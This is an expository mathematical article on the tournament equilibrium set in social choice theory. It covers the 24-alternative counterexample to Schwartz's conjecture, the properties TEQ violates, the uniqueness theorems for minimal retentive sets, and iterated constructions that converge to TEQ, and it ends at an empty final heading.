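TEQ selects all 24 alternatives in the tournament that Brandt and Seedig published in 2013. If one alternative, y₁, wins a single comparison it previously lost and nothing else changes, TEQ selects only twelve alternatives, and y₁ is not among them. The tournament is small enough that readers can check this by hand, along with TEQ's violations of the union property and the strong superset property.

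### The tournament

Twelve of the alternatives, x₁ to x₁₂, form a set X, and the other twelve, y₁ to y₁₂, form a set Y. The results within Y copy those within X, so y₁ beats y₂, for example, because x₁ beats x₂. X splits into X₁ (x₁ to x₆) and X₂ (x₇ to x₁₂), and Y splits into Y₁ and Y₂ in the same way. Between X and Y, every member of one group beats every member of the next, in the same ring as in the doubling construction: Y₁ beats X₁, X₁ beats Y₂, Y₂ beats X₂, and X₂ beats Y₁.

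The table lists the dominators of each member of X and the ones that TEQ selects from them.

| Alternative | Dominators in X | Dominators in Y | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₄, x₅, x₆, x₈, x₉, x₁₂ | all of Y₁ | x₄, x₈, x₁₂ |
| x₂ | x₁, x₆, x₇, x₁₀, x₁₂ | all of Y₁ | x₆, x₁₀, x₁₂ |
| x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₆, x₇, x₉, x₁₀ | all of Y₁ | x₆, x₇, x₉ |
| x₄ | x₂, x₃, x₇, x₈, x₁₁ | all of Y₁ | x₂, x₇, x₁₁ |
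| x₅ | x₂, x₃, x₄, x₈, x₁₀, x₁₁ | all of Y₁ | x₂, x₈, x₁₀ |
| x₆ | x₄, x₅, x₉, x₁₁, x₁₂ | all of Y₁ | x₄, x₉, x₁₁ |
| x₇ | x₁, x₅, x₆, x₁₁, x₁₂ | all of Y₂ | x₁, x₅, x₁₁ |
| x₈ | x₂, x₃, x₆, x₇, x₁₂ | all of Y₂ | x₃, x₆, x₁₂ |
| x₉ | x₂, x₄, x₅, x₇, x₈ | all of Y₂ | x₂, x₅, x₇ |
| x₁₀ | x₁, x₄, x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉ | all of Y₂ | x₄, x₆, x₇ |
| x₁₁ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₈, x₉, x₁₀ | all of Y₂ | x₁, x₂, x₈ |
| x₁₂ | x₃, x₄, x₅, x₉, x₁₀, x₁₁ | all of Y₂ | x₃, x₄, x₉ |

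Every alternative in the tournament has 11 or 12 dominators, so no two alternatives differ by more than one victory. McGarvey's construction, with one voter added to make the number odd, turns the tournament into an election with 553 voters.

### Checking one line of the table

The dominators of x₇ are x₁, x₅, x₆, x₁₁, x₁₂ and the six members of Y₂. To find which of these eleven TEQ selects, we compare them with each other. Since X₁ beats Y₂ and Y₂ beats X₂, every member of Y₂ loses to x₁, x₅ and x₆, and beats x₁₁ and x₁₂.

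| Member of D(x₇) | Its dominators within D(x₇) | Serious challengers within D(x₇) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₅, x₆, x₁₂ | x₅ |
| x₅ | x₁₁ | x₁₁ |
| x₆ | x₅, x₁₁, x₁₂ | x₁₁ |
| x₁₁ | x₁, all of Y₂ | x₁ |
| x₁₂ | x₅, x₁₁, all of Y₂ | x₅, x₁₁, at least one member of Y₂ |
| Any member of Y₂ | x₁, x₅, x₆, some of Y₂ | x₅ |

A retentive set within D(x₇) that contains x₁ must also contain x₅, which requires x₁₁, which in turn requires x₁, so {x₁, x₅, x₁₁} is retentive. Every other member of D(x₇) also leads to x₅ or x₁₁, and so to the same three alternatives. TEQ therefore selects x₁, x₅ and x₁₁ from D(x₇).

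All six members of Y₂ beat x₇, but none is a serious challenger. Within D(x₇), they beat only x₁₁, x₁₂ and one another. Because x₁ beats both x₁₁ and all of Y₂, it is the only serious challenger of x₁₁ there, which excludes Y₂ from the serious challengers of x₇.

Brandt and Seedig call checking all the answers "rather tedious", but composition-consistency shortens the work. Within D(x₇), the six members of Y₂ form a block, because each of the other five dominators either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Which blocks win under TEQ doesn't depend on what is inside them, so we can replace these six with a single alternative. The same replacement works in every line of the table, so each check involves at most seven alternatives.

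The answers for X carry over to Y because the outsiders that beat a given alternative are in the same position in both cases. The outsiders that beat a member of Y₁ are those in X₂, which also beat the rest of Y₁ and lose to Y₂. Likewise, the outsiders that beat a member of X₁ are those in Y₁, which also beat the rest of X₁ and lose to X₂. The corresponding comparison holds for Y₂ and X₂. The serious challengers of y₁ are therefore y₄, y₈ and y₁₂, and those of the other members of Y are found in the same way.

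### Two minimal retentive sets

Every serious challenger of a member of X is in X, and the same is true of Y, so both sets are retentive.

X is minimal because a retentive set that contains any member of X must contain all of it. Starting from x₁ and repeatedly adding serious challengers produces all of X. The first step adds x₄, x₈ and x₁₂, the second adds x₂, x₃, x₆, x₇, x₉ and x₁₁, and the third adds x₅ and x₁₀. Following serious challengers from any other member of X leads back to x₁. The alternative x₁ is a serious challenger of both x₇ and x₁₁. Each of x₃, x₄, x₆, x₉ and x₁₀ has at least one of x₇ and x₁₁ as a serious challenger, and each of x₂, x₅, x₈ and x₁₂ has a serious challenger among those five.

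The same holds for Y. In the contestation graph, X and Y are separate components with no arrows between them, so TEQ selects all 24 alternatives.

### The union property

X remains a minimal retentive set when members of Y are removed. For any x in X, TEQ selects none of the removed alternatives from D(x). Since D(x) has at most 12 members, and TEQ has the strong superset property in tournaments of up to 14 alternatives, the removal does not change TEQ's choice from D(x). Yang proved that every tournament of up to 14 alternatives has a unique minimal retentive set, so TEQ selects exactly X from X together with any one or two members of Y.

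TEQ selects every alternative from X ∪ Y. So Y has a smallest subset Y′ for which TEQ does not select X from X ∪ Y′. If we delete one member of Y′, TEQ selects X, and the same happens if we delete a different member instead. The union of these two smaller sets is X ∪ Y′, so the union property requires TEQ to select X from X ∪ Y′. The property fails because TEQ makes a different selection.

This argument does not identify the two groups, but the table does. Suppose y₁ leaves the full tournament. Of the remaining alternatives, only y₇ and y₁₁ had y₁ as a serious challenger. Within D(y₇), y₁ had kept out the six members of X₁, just as x₁ keeps Y₂ out of D(x₇). Once y₁ is gone, y₁₁ loses only to members of X₁ within this group, and the serious challengers there form a new circle:

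- y₁₁ loses seriously to one or more members of X₁.
- All members of X₁ lose seriously to y₅.
- y₅ loses seriously to y₁₁.

So at least one member of X₁ is now a serious challenger of y₇. The same happens to y₁₁, where y₂, y₁₀ and at least one member of X₁ form the circle.

All other members of Y keep their serious challengers. Before y₁ was removed, following these challengers led to y₁, and the last step was always from y₇ or y₁₁. So any retentive set that contains a remaining member of Y also contains y₇ or y₁₁, hence a member of X, and hence all of X. TEQ therefore selects only X from these 23 alternatives.

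TEQ also selects X if we remove y₃ instead of y₁. y₃ was a serious challenger only to y₈ and y₁₂, and members of X₁ replace it for both. The two sets of 23 alternatives together contain all 24, but TEQ selects both X and Y from the whole tournament.

### One more victory

Reversing a single result shows that monotonicity fails. In the original tournament, y₁ wins despite losing to y₈. Suppose y₁ now beats y₈ and all other results stay the same.

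Before the change, the dominators of y₁ were y₄, y₅, y₆, y₈, y₉, y₁₂ and all of X₂. Within this group, y₄ lost to y₈ and X₂, but y₈ also beat X₂, so TEQ selected only y₈ from the dominators of y₄. After the change, y₈ no longer dominates y₁, and y₄ loses only to X₂ within the group. The members of X₂ lose to y₉ and y₁₂, and y₉ beats y₁₂. y₉ loses to y₄ and y₅, and y₄ beats y₅. TEQ now selects y₄, y₉ and at least one member of X₂ from the dominators of y₁.

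Any retentive set that contains y₁ must therefore contain all of X. But X is still a minimal retentive set, because no member of X is dominated by both y₁ and y₈, so the reversal doesn't change the serious challengers of any member. No minimal retentive set therefore contains y₁, which means y₁ is not in the tournament equilibrium set. It is excluded because it now beats y₈, the only alternative that protected it from X₂.

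TEQ also excludes the rest of Y, so it selects X alone. A second minimal retentive set would still be retentive if y₁ were removed, but we already know that X is then the only minimal retentive set.

The same pair of tournaments violates independence of unchosen alternatives. After the change, y₁ and y₈ are both losers. Restoring the original result between them makes them winners again, along with the ten other members of Y.

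This can depend on a single ballot. In McGarvey's election, one voter ranks y₈ first and y₁ second. If the extra voter ranks y₁ above y₈, then y₈ beats y₁ by only one vote. If the voter who ranks y₈ first then moves y₁ into first place, y₁ beats y₈ by one vote and no other majority changes, but y₁ drops out of the winning set.

### A losing alternative that changes the outcome

The strong superset property concerns removing unchosen alternatives, and the original tournament has none. As in the earlier argument about a smallest counterexample, we can add one, z, that loses to all of X and beats all of Y. X is still a minimal retentive set.

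No retentive set among the dominators of any member of Y can now consist only of members of Y, because z beats every member of Y. A retentive set that contains z also contains a member of X, since only members of X beat z.

Every member of Y therefore has a serious challenger in X, and so does z. This leaves X as the only minimal retentive set, so TEQ selects X from the 25 alternatives. If z is removed, TEQ selects all 24 remaining alternatives, including twelve that it did not select before. This violates both the weak and strong superset properties.

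For a group that uses TEQ, z is a spoiler, because its presence shuts out twelve alternatives even though z itself loses. Supporters of those twelve have a reason to have z withdrawn, and supporters of X have a reason to keep it in the race.

### Local reversal symmetry

The tournament came out of a search for violations of another condition. Brandt and colleagues, in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, call it local reversal symmetry. It concerns what happens when all the results of one alternative a are reversed, so that a beats its former dominators and loses to everything it used to beat. The condition has two halves:

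- If a loses before the reversal, it must win afterwards.
- If a wins before the reversal, it must lose afterwards.

The earlier five-alternative tournament illustrates the first half. In it, e beats only b, and TEQ selects a, b and c. After the reversal, e beats a, c and d and loses only to b. The serious challenger of e is now b, the serious challenger of b is a, and the serious challenger of a is e, so TEQ selects a, b and e.

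The first half matters because Brandt and colleagues proved that every stable tournament solution must satisfy it, though it is not obvious why a sensible rule should respond this way when every result of one alternative is reversed.

Suppose that a stable rule S violates it, and that S does not choose some alternative a either before or after the reversal. We remove a and make two copies, X and Y, of the remaining tournament. In each copy, the alternatives that beat a before the reversal form the first group, X₁ or Y₁, and those that lost to a form the second, X₂ or Y₂. We then join the copies in the same ring as before.

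Suppose we add a single member y of Y to X. If y comes from Y₂, it loses to X₁ and beats X₂, as a did originally. If y comes from Y₁, it beats X₁ and loses to X₂, as a did after the reversal. In either case, S does not select y, so by the strong superset property, S makes the same choice from X and y together as from X alone. Since this holds for every y in Y, repeated use of the union property shows that S also makes that choice from X and Y together. Its winners are then all in X. But the same argument with X and Y exchanged puts all the winners in Y. No rule can satisfy both conclusions, so S cannot be stable.

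The proof does not use retentive sets or chains, so it works for any tournament solution. To show that a solution is unstable, it is enough to find one alternative that loses both ways in a tournament about half the size of the resulting counterexample.

For TEQ, the tournament consists of X and one more alternative, v. Originally v loses to x₁ through x₆ and beats x₇ through x₁₂. Each member of X has the serious challengers listed in the table, because v either does not beat that member or is in the same position as the outsiders in the table. All the dominators of v are in X, so a retentive set that contains v must contain all of X. TEQ therefore selects only X, and by the same reasoning it also excludes v after the reversal. Joining two copies of X in the ring therefore gives the 24-alternative tournament.

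Brandt and colleagues found this 13-alternative tournament by an exhaustive computer search and report that no smaller one violates the first half. A violation with 12 alternatives would have led to a counterexample with 22, so this method cannot produce one with fewer than 24. Any smaller counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture must have a different structure. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) still cite the 24-alternative tournament as the explicit counterexample.

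Searching much further in this way is hardly feasible. Seedig quotes B. McKay, who wrote the software that generates the tournaments, as saying in 2008 that one could list every tournament with 13 alternatives "if the future of life on earth depended on it".

Local reversal symmetry also limits how selective a stable rule can be. For any alternative a, the tournaments on a given set of alternatives can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that all of a's results are reversed. A stable rule must select a in at least one tournament of each pair, and so in at least half of all tournaments. This holds for every alternative, so a stable rule selects at least half of the alternatives on average when a fair coin decides each result. A rule that satisfies the second half of local reversal symmetry selects at most half of them on average.

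TEQ violates the second half with only six alternatives. In the earlier tournament where five alternatives form a ring and a sixth beats two of them, TEQ selects the sixth, and still selects it after all five of its results are reversed. This violation does not show that TEQ is unstable, because a stable rule need not satisfy the second half.

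## For which tournaments is the rule known to behave well?

TEQ has all five basic properties in every tournament with at most 14 alternatives. For larger tournaments, several theorems guarantee a unique minimal retentive set when the pairwise results follow certain patterns. The most useful theorem requires only that some alternative lose to at most four others.

### What the computer searches found

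In *A Computational Analysis of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2008), Brandt and colleagues checked every tournament with up to ten alternatives and found only one minimal retentive set in each. They also checked all regular tournaments (those in which every alternative has the same number of victories) with up to 13 alternatives, and all tournaments of another special type, described below, with up to 20. They called the result "mild evidence" that TEQ is monotonic.

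By 2010 the exhaustive check covered tournaments with up to 12 alternatives. There are about 154 billion tournaments with 12 alternatives and about 48.5 trillion with 13, if those that differ only in the names of the alternatives are counted as one.

The same study also searched billions of random tournaments with up to 50 alternatives and found no counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture. It would probably have found one if counterexamples were common. Houy had already found a tournament with 11 alternatives that refutes a stronger conjecture, one that implies Schwartz's. Brandt and colleagues report that the exhaustive check found no smaller tournament that refutes this stronger conjecture, and that the random search quite frequently found further counterexamples to it. Among random tournaments, counterexamples to Schwartz's conjecture must be much rarer than counterexamples to the stronger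 one.

It is hard to say how much rarer. If a fair coin decides each of the 276 pairwise results among 24 alternatives, there are 2²⁷⁶ equally likely tournaments, and at most 24! of them are relabelled copies of the known 24-alternative counterexample. One draw therefore has a chance of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ of producing it. Other counterexamples of that size may well exist, but a few billion draws would be unlikely to produce one unless there were an astronomical number of them.

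### Captain edges

Yang raised the limit from 12 to 14 without listing the tournaments with 13 and 14 alternatives. He studied the internal structure of minimal retentive sets, mainly using captain edges. A captain edge is a pair in which a beats b and no alternative beats both. Yang calls a the captain of b.

If a is the captain of b, then a beats every other dominator of b, because no alternative beats both a and b. This makes a the Condorcet winner in D(b), so TEQ selects only a from that set. Any retentive set that contains b must therefore also contain a. In the five-alternative example, c is the captain of a, a is the captain of b and d, and b is the captain of c. Alternative e has no captain, because its dominators form a cycle.

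Captain edges are useful because we can recognize them without looking at the whole tournament. Suppose a and b belong to a retentive set R, a beats b, and no member of R beats both. Then no outsider beats both either:

1. Everything TEQ selects from D(b) is in R, and a beats all the other members of R in D(b). If TEQ did not select a, then a would be an outsider that beats every member of a retentive set, which is impossible.
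2. So a belongs to a minimal retentive set of D(b). If anything in D(b) beat a, TEQ would select at least one such alternative from a's dominators there, and it would belong to the same minimal retentive set. But a beats all the other members of that set.

Yang proved this for minimal retentive sets, and Dickey and Terzoglou extended it to all retentive sets.

### Why small minimal retentive sets are scarce

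Suppose captain edges inside a minimal retentive set R form a cycle of any length. Each alternative on the cycle has only one serious challenger, the alternative before it, so the cycle is itself retentive. Since R is minimal, the cycle must include every member of R.

This rules out minimal retentive sets with four members. In three of the four different tournaments on four alternatives, some of the alternatives beat all the rest, so the members could not all reach one another by arrows. The fourth is the earlier example in which a, b and c form a circle and d beats only b. In that tournament, c is the captain of a, a of b, and b of c, so the captains form a circle that leaves out d.

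Yang used a computer to discard tournaments with six to ten members that contain a smaller set which would remain retentive no matter how many outsiders were added.

| Members | Different tournaments | Number that can form a minimal retentive set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 56 | 2 |
| 7 | 456 | 26 |
| 8 | 6,880 | at most 395 |
| 9 | 191,536 | at most 30,596 |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | at most 3,881,175 |

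The last three entries are only upper bounds, and Yang thinks they could be improved considerably. His test requires the members of the smaller set to have at most five dominators, which becomes less common as tournaments grow.

### From 12 alternatives to 14

Yang showed that no tournament with at most 14 alternatives has two minimal retentive sets. Two such sets would have no members in common, so the smaller would have at most seven. Neither could have one, two or four members, and Yang ruled out three, five, six and seven in turn.

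Suppose one minimal retentive set has three members, a, b and c, and another, S, has at most 12. Every alternative outside {a, b, c} loses to at least two of its members, so no alternative beats two of them. The members of S have on average at most 5.5 dominators within S, so some member v has at most five. At least two of a, b and c also beat v, say a and b. Everything TEQ selects from D(v) is in S, so a minimal retentive set within D(v) has one, three or five members.

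- If it has one member, that alternative beats everything else in D(v), including both a and b, which is impossible.
- If it has three, at least two of them beat a and at least two beat b. One of the three must then beat both, which is again impossible.
- If it has five, it is one of the two types in the table. Yang excludes both with a longer argument about their captain edges.

He also showed that a set with five members cannot occur with another of up to ten, a set with six members with another of six to eight, or a set with seven members with another of seven. Together these cases cover every tournament with up to 14 alternatives. The last case took up much of the paper because he had to go through the 26 types of seven-member sets.

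The smallest counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture therefore has between 15 and 24 alternatives, and Dickey and Terzoglou's paper of November 2026 leaves both limits unchanged. Yang's exclusions also narrow the case of 15 alternatives. Every alternative in a smallest counterexample belongs to one of the two sets, so the sets would have to have six and nine members, or seven and eight.

Yang conjectures that if a tournament of any size has a minimal retentive set with three members, it has no other minimal retentive set. Nobody has proved this.

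### Patterns that rule out a second set

A tournament is locally transitive if, for every alternative, the alternatives it beats form a chain and so do the alternatives that beat it. The 2008 search checked these tournaments up to 20 alternatives. Yang proved that every locally transitive tournament, whatever its size, has a unique minimal retentive set.

If there is no Condorcet winner, every alternative has a captain, the one at the top of the chain of its dominators. Moving repeatedly from an alternative to its captain never leaves a minimal retentive set, so the path eventually enters a cycle. Two minimal retentive sets would therefore give two disjoint cycles of captain edges, which can be ruled out by counting victories.

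In a circle with k members, each member loses to its captain and cannot beat two adjacent members. If k were even, each member would beat at most (k − 2)/2 others in the circle, but the average is (k − 1)/2, so k must be odd. An alternative outside the circle also cannot beat two adjacent members, so it beats at most (k − 1)/2 of them, which is less than half. Two separate circles therefore cannot exist, because the members of each would win less than half of the comparisons between the circles, and every comparison has a winner.

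In *When Does Schwartz Conjecture Hold?* (2015), Mnich, Shrestha and Yang looked for small patterns that every counterexample must contain. One pattern has five alternatives v₁ to v₅ in a ring, each beating the next two, except that v₂ beats v₁. This is Schwartz's five-alternative example, with e, a, b, d and c as v₁ to v₅. A tournament without this pattern has a unique minimal retentive set.

Their proof first deals with tournaments whose only blocks are single alternatives and the whole tournament. Gaku Liu, who co-wrote the 2011 disproof, proved that such a tournament either is a ring in which each alternative beats the half of the others that follow it, or splits into three groups, any two of which together form a chain. In the ring, captain edges run through all the alternatives, so the whole ring is the only retentive set.

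In the second case, there is no Condorcet winner. The tops of the three chains are three different alternatives that form a cycle. Every other alternative belongs to two of the chains and loses to both their tops, so the three tops are a minimal retentive set. There is no other minimal retentive set, because each remaining alternative has at least one of the three tops among its serious challengers. If all three tops beat the alternative, they form a minimal retentive set among its dominators. If the alternative beats one of the tops, it also beats the rest of that top's group. Its dominators then lie in the other two groups, which form a chain, and the top of that chain is a serious challenger because it beats all the other dominators.

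Because TEQ is composition-consistent, a tournament made up of blocks has a unique minimal retentive set if the tournament between the blocks has one and each block has one. For example, if 50 candidates fall into ten blocks of five similar candidates, there is only one minimal retentive set, because ten and five are both below the limit of 14.

Every counterexample must also contain a second pattern, in which four alternatives form a chain and a fifth beats the first and third but loses to the second and fourth. Mnich and colleagues also proved uniqueness for critical tournaments, which have no blocks, although removing any alternative creates one. There are only three critical tournaments for each odd number of alternatives from five upwards.

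Another of their theorems is too broad as stated. According to it, a tournament has a unique minimal retentive set whenever the largest number of three-alternative circles with no common members equals the smallest number of alternatives whose removal destroys all such circles. Extending the 24-alternative tournament gives a counterexample. Each original alternative c gets two newcomers, so that c beats the first, the first beats the second, and the second beats c. The original alternatives win all other comparisons with newcomers, and the newcomers form a chain. Both numbers are then 24, because there are 24 separate circles and removing the original alternatives leaves a chain. The newcomer that beats c loses to all the other dominators of c, so it does not change the serious challengers, and the tournament still has two minimal retentive sets.

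The proof does work if the two numbers are also equal in every subtournament. Tournaments that meet this condition cannot contain Schwartz's example, where the numbers are one and two, so the theorem about that pattern already covers them.

Requiring a tournament to avoid a pattern is restrictive. If a fair coin decides each result, any five given alternatives form Schwartz's example with probability 120/1,024, or about 12%, so almost every large random tournament contains it somewhere. The theorems are more useful for narrowing the search for a counterexample than for understanding typical elections.

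### One alternative with few dominators

Dickey and Terzoglou's condition is much easier to meet. They prove that a tournament of any size has a unique minimal retentive set if at least one alternative has at most four dominators, regardless of how the other alternatives fare against each other.

Suppose that v has at most four dominators and that R and S are two minimal retentive sets. Each has at least three members, and an outsider loses to at least two members of each. There are two possibilities:

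- If v belongs to neither set, each contains exactly two of its dominators.
- If v belongs to one of them, say R, then S contains at least two of its dominators. R contains at least one, because TEQ selects something from D(v). So R contains one or two, and S contains two or three.

Both possibilities are compatible with the limit of four, so counting is not enough. The rest of the proof uses captain edges.

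Let S be a minimal retentive set that does not contain v, and suppose that exactly two of its members, c and d, beat v, with c beating d. Any other member y of S loses to v, so v belongs to D(y). TEQ selects only members of S from D(y), and v cannot beat all of them, so one of them beats v and must be c or d. Since c or d beats y, y cannot beat both. So no member of S beats both c and d, which makes c the captain of d within S and therefore in the whole tournament. Dickey and Terzoglou show with more work that if three members of S beat v, there is also a captain edge among those three.

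If v belongs to R, TEQ selects only members of R from D(v), which contains at most two of them. A minimal retentive set never has two members, so TEQ selects a single alternative, which beats all the other dominators of v. Those other dominators include both ends of a captain edge in S, and no alternative can beat both ends.

**If v belongs to neither set,** its dominators are a and b in R and c and d in S, where a is the captain of b and c is the captain of d. None of these four alternatives can beat both members of the other pair. There are four comparisons between the pairs, so each alternative wins exactly one. Let p be whichever of c and d beats a, and let q be the other. Then b beats p, and q beats b.

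TEQ selects only members of R from D(a), and p, which is in D(a), cannot beat all of them. So some member x of R beats both a and p. Because c and d form a captain edge, x cannot beat q as well, so q beats x. The dominators of x also include v, since a and b are the only members of R that beat v, and x is neither. Everything TEQ selects from D(x) is in R, and b is the only member of R in D(x) that can beat v. A minimal retentive set of three or more would contain at least two alternatives that beat v, so TEQ must select b alone. Then b must beat everything else in D(x), but q is in D(x) and beats b, a contradiction that completes the proof.

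With ten alternatives, the average number of dominators is 4.5, so at least one alternative has four or fewer. The theorem therefore covers every tournament with up to ten alternatives, and its proof replaces the computer check of about ten million cases. With 11 alternatives, it covers all but the regular tournaments, where every alternative has exactly five dominators. The 2008 search had checked those separately.

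The condition is easy to check in larger elections. If one of 40 candidates loses to only three others, for example, there is a unique minimal retentive set. The strong superset property also requires uniqueness in every subtournament. This holds if all the alternatives can be removed one at a time, each with at most four dominators among those still present. Every subtournament then contains an alternative with at most four dominators, namely whichever of its members was removed first. TEQ is therefore stable for all choices among these alternatives, although finding the winners can still be very hard.

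Dickey and Terzoglou do not know whether five dominators would also be enough. In the 24-alternative tournament, every alternative has at least 11 dominators, which leaves a wide gap between the theorem and the known counterexample.

### Do such rare failures matter?

Yang writes that TEQ satisfies the desirable properties for all practical purposes. He argues that many real tournaments are small, because comparing many alternatives takes too much information, and that counterexamples appear to be extremely rare.

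Schwartz's conjecture held in all 354 tournaments that Seedig took from PrefLib's data on real preferences. In each, the uncovered set had at most four alternatives. Every minimal retentive set lies within the uncovered set, and four alternatives are too few to contain two such sets. This result applies to the full sets of alternatives and does not settle what happens after some of them withdraw.

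If a rule violates axioms (formal properties such as monotonicity) only rarely, that could also be a reason against judging rules by axioms, as Brandt and colleagues suggested for the minimal extending set. But no one knew of a concrete violation by that rule at the time, whereas anyone can check TEQ's failures in the 24-alternative tournament.

The usual reply is that an axiom is a claim about all cases, so even one rare exception refutes it. The 2008 paper, written before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true, contains a similarly strict view. It describes a non-monotonic TEQ as "compromised as a solution concept" and the problem of computing it as moot.

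That verdict seems too harsh for a committee with 14 or fewer candidates, since Yang's result establishes that TEQ is monotonic for every tournament of that size. The rarity of failures is, however, a reason not to rely on a simple yes-or-no table of properties. Such a table gives TEQ and the Copeland rule the same mark for the strong superset property, although the Copeland rule violates it with five alternatives and TEQ always satisfies it with fewer than 15.

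With more candidates, the defence of TEQ depends on how often the rule fails, which in turn depends on how the tournaments arise. We can learn little from tournaments generated by coin flips about an election in which interested parties decide who stands, even though those parties cannot dictate how people vote. A rule proven to have the properties in every tournament needs no assumption about frequencies, which gives it an advantage provided that it is about as selective as TEQ. Seedig, who helped find the 24-alternative tournament, concluded in his thesis that the bipartisan set was the most desirable tournament solution, largely because of its stability.

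## What happens when the same construction is applied to other rules?

The definition of TEQ uses TEQ itself to select among the dominators of each alternative. Using a simpler rule for that step gives a new rule without the full recursion. One such rule is monotonic and stable in tournaments of every size, and easy to compute.

For any tournament solution S, an S-retentive set contains, for each of its members a, everything that S selects from D(a). The new rule, S°, selects every alternative that belongs to at least one minimal S-retentive set. Brandt described this operation in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, and he and his colleagues later worked out its consequences in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*.

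TEQ is the only rule that the operation leaves unchanged. The equation S = S° is the recursive definition of TEQ with S in place of TEQ, and only one rule satisfies that definition.

The simplest starting point is the trivial rule, which selects every alternative. A set is retentive for this rule if it contains all the dominators of its members. The smallest such set is the top cycle, so applying the construction once to the trivial rule gives the top cycle.

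Applying the construction a second time gives a more selective rule. In the five-alternative example, the top cycle selects the same alternatives as TEQ from every set of dominators, so the new rule also selects a, b and c.

### Every starting rule leads to TEQ

After k rounds, the resulting rule agrees with TEQ in every tournament with at most 2k + 1 alternatives, whatever rule we start from. The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, the claim holds because every rule selects the only alternative in a tournament of one.

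Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 rounds, and take a tournament with at most 2k + 1 alternatives.

1. If some alternative z loses to all the others, no minimal retentive set contains z. A retentive set that contains z also contains one of its dominators, and removing z leaves a retentive set because z dominates nobody.
2. Every alternative other than such a z has at most 2k − 1 dominators, since neither the alternative itself nor at least one it beats can be among them.
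3. The rule after k − 1 rounds therefore makes the same selections as TEQ from all the dominator sets that matter. The minimal retentive sets are the same, and so are the winners after k rounds.

For n alternatives, ⌊n/2⌋ rounds are enough. A better starting rule saves only a few rounds. Brandt and colleagues show that if S first differs from TEQ in a tournament with m alternatives, covering all tournaments with up to n ≥ m alternatives requires ⌊(n − m)/2⌋ + 1 rounds.

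| Starting rule | First differs from TEQ at | Rounds needed for up to 24 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rule | 2 alternatives | 12 |
| Top cycle | 4 | 11 |
| Copeland rule | 4 | 11 |
| Uncovered set | 5 | 10 |
| Banks set | 5 | 10 |
| Bipartisan set | 6 | 10 |
| Minimal covering set | 8 | 9 |

To see why fewer rounds don't suffice, we can add two alternatives y and z to a tournament T, so that every member of T beats y, y beats z, and z beats every member of T. If S is Condorcet-consistent, S° selects y, z and whatever S selects from T, by the same argument as for TEQ when T replaced one alternative in a circle of three. This also holds if S is the trivial rule, since both S and S° then select everything.

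So if S differs from TEQ in T, S° differs from TEQ in the enlarged tournament, and each further pair of alternatives delays agreement by another round. For example, adding nine such pairs to a tournament with two alternatives gives one with 20. The trivial rule selects all 20, and so do the rules after one to nine rounds. The tenth round drops the one alternative that TEQ rejects. A choice can therefore stay the same for several rounds and still change later.

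This process differs from applying a rule repeatedly to its own winners, which produces the iterated uncovered set from the uncovered set. Moser (2013), in *A note on contestation-based tournament solutions*, studied another kind of repetition, which successively eliminates contested alternatives, and found it of limited use for choosing. Without a Condorcet winner, every alternative has a serious challenger, so being contested does not by itself distinguish any alternative.

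### When the choices shrink towards TEQ

The sequence is most useful if each choice set lies within the previous one and contains TEQ's choice set. To see when this happens, suppose a rule Q always selects everything that a rule P selects. Every Q-retentive set is then also P-retentive, because Q-retentiveness is at least as strict a condition. If minimal P-retentive sets are always unique, any two P-retentive sets share a member, and so do any two Q-retentive sets. The minimal Q-retentive set then contains the minimal P-retentive set, so Q° selects everything that P° selects.

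When P is TEQ, this shows that S° contains TEQ's choice if S does. When P and Q are successive rules, it shows that if one round shrinks the choice, the next cannot enlarge it. Both steps rely on TEQ having a unique minimal retentive set, which holds for up to 14 alternatives. At these sizes, the trivial rule, the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the minimal covering set all produce shrinking sequences.

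With 14 alternatives, a computer can find TEQ directly, so there is little need to approximate it. But the argument also applies to larger tournaments, as long as uniqueness holds in the tournament and its subtournaments. Dickey and Terzoglou proved uniqueness for tournaments of any size in which every subtournament has an alternative with at most four dominators. In those tournaments too, the rounds starting from the trivial rule give smaller and smaller sets that contain all the TEQ winners.

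Minimal retentive sets can also fail to be unique for rules in the sequence that starts from the trivial rule. In slides from 2010, when Schwartz's conjecture was still open, Brandt and colleagues described a series of increasingly difficult conjectures, one for each of these rules. Each conjecture states that minimal retentive sets are unique for that rule, and each implies the ones before it. The 24-alternative tournament of Brandt and Seedig refutes the conjectures for all rules from the sixth round on. No alternative in this tournament has more than 12 dominators, and after six rounds the rule agrees with TEQ on sets of that size, so the two halves of the tournament are disjoint retentive sets for that rule as well as for TEQ. This argument does not settle the conjectures for the rules after two to five rounds.

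### Why each round is easy and the limit is not

We can find the winners under S° from a contestation graph, as with TEQ, but with S determining the arrows. With n alternatives, this takes n applications of S and some routine work on the graph, so S° is computable in polynomial time if S is. The converse also holds, because we can find what S selects from a tournament T by adding y and z to T and computing S°.

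Computing k rounds requires applying S once to the common dominators of each chain of k alternatives. With 50 alternatives, three rounds require at most 19,600 applications, which is feasible. However, reaching TEQ from the trivial rule can take 25 rounds, which could require up to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ applications.

For any fixed number of rounds k, the running time is polynomial in n. But the number of rounds needed to guarantee TEQ's choice grows with n, so this method does not compute TEQ in polynomial time, and no known method does.

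### Which properties the new rule inherits

If minimal S-retentive sets are unique in every tournament, S° inherits the strong superset property, the weak superset property and independence of unchosen alternatives from S. It also inherits monotonicity and the union property if S has the strong superset property as well.

The proofs follow the earlier inductions for TEQ, where we had to assume that TEQ had the property in smaller tournaments. But we know that S has the property in tournaments of every size, so we only need to prove uniqueness.

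In the other direction, if S° has any of the five basic properties, then S has it too, even without uniqueness. If S violates a property in some tournament, adding y and z produces a tournament in which S° violates it. Repeating the construction can therefore only move the smallest violation to a larger tournament. The Banks set violates the strong superset property in a tournament with five alternatives, so after k rounds the resulting rule still violates it in one with 5 + 2k alternatives. Repetition can produce a rule with all five properties only if the starting rule already has them, as the trivial rule and the top cycle do.

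### Why the top cycle has only one minimal retentive set

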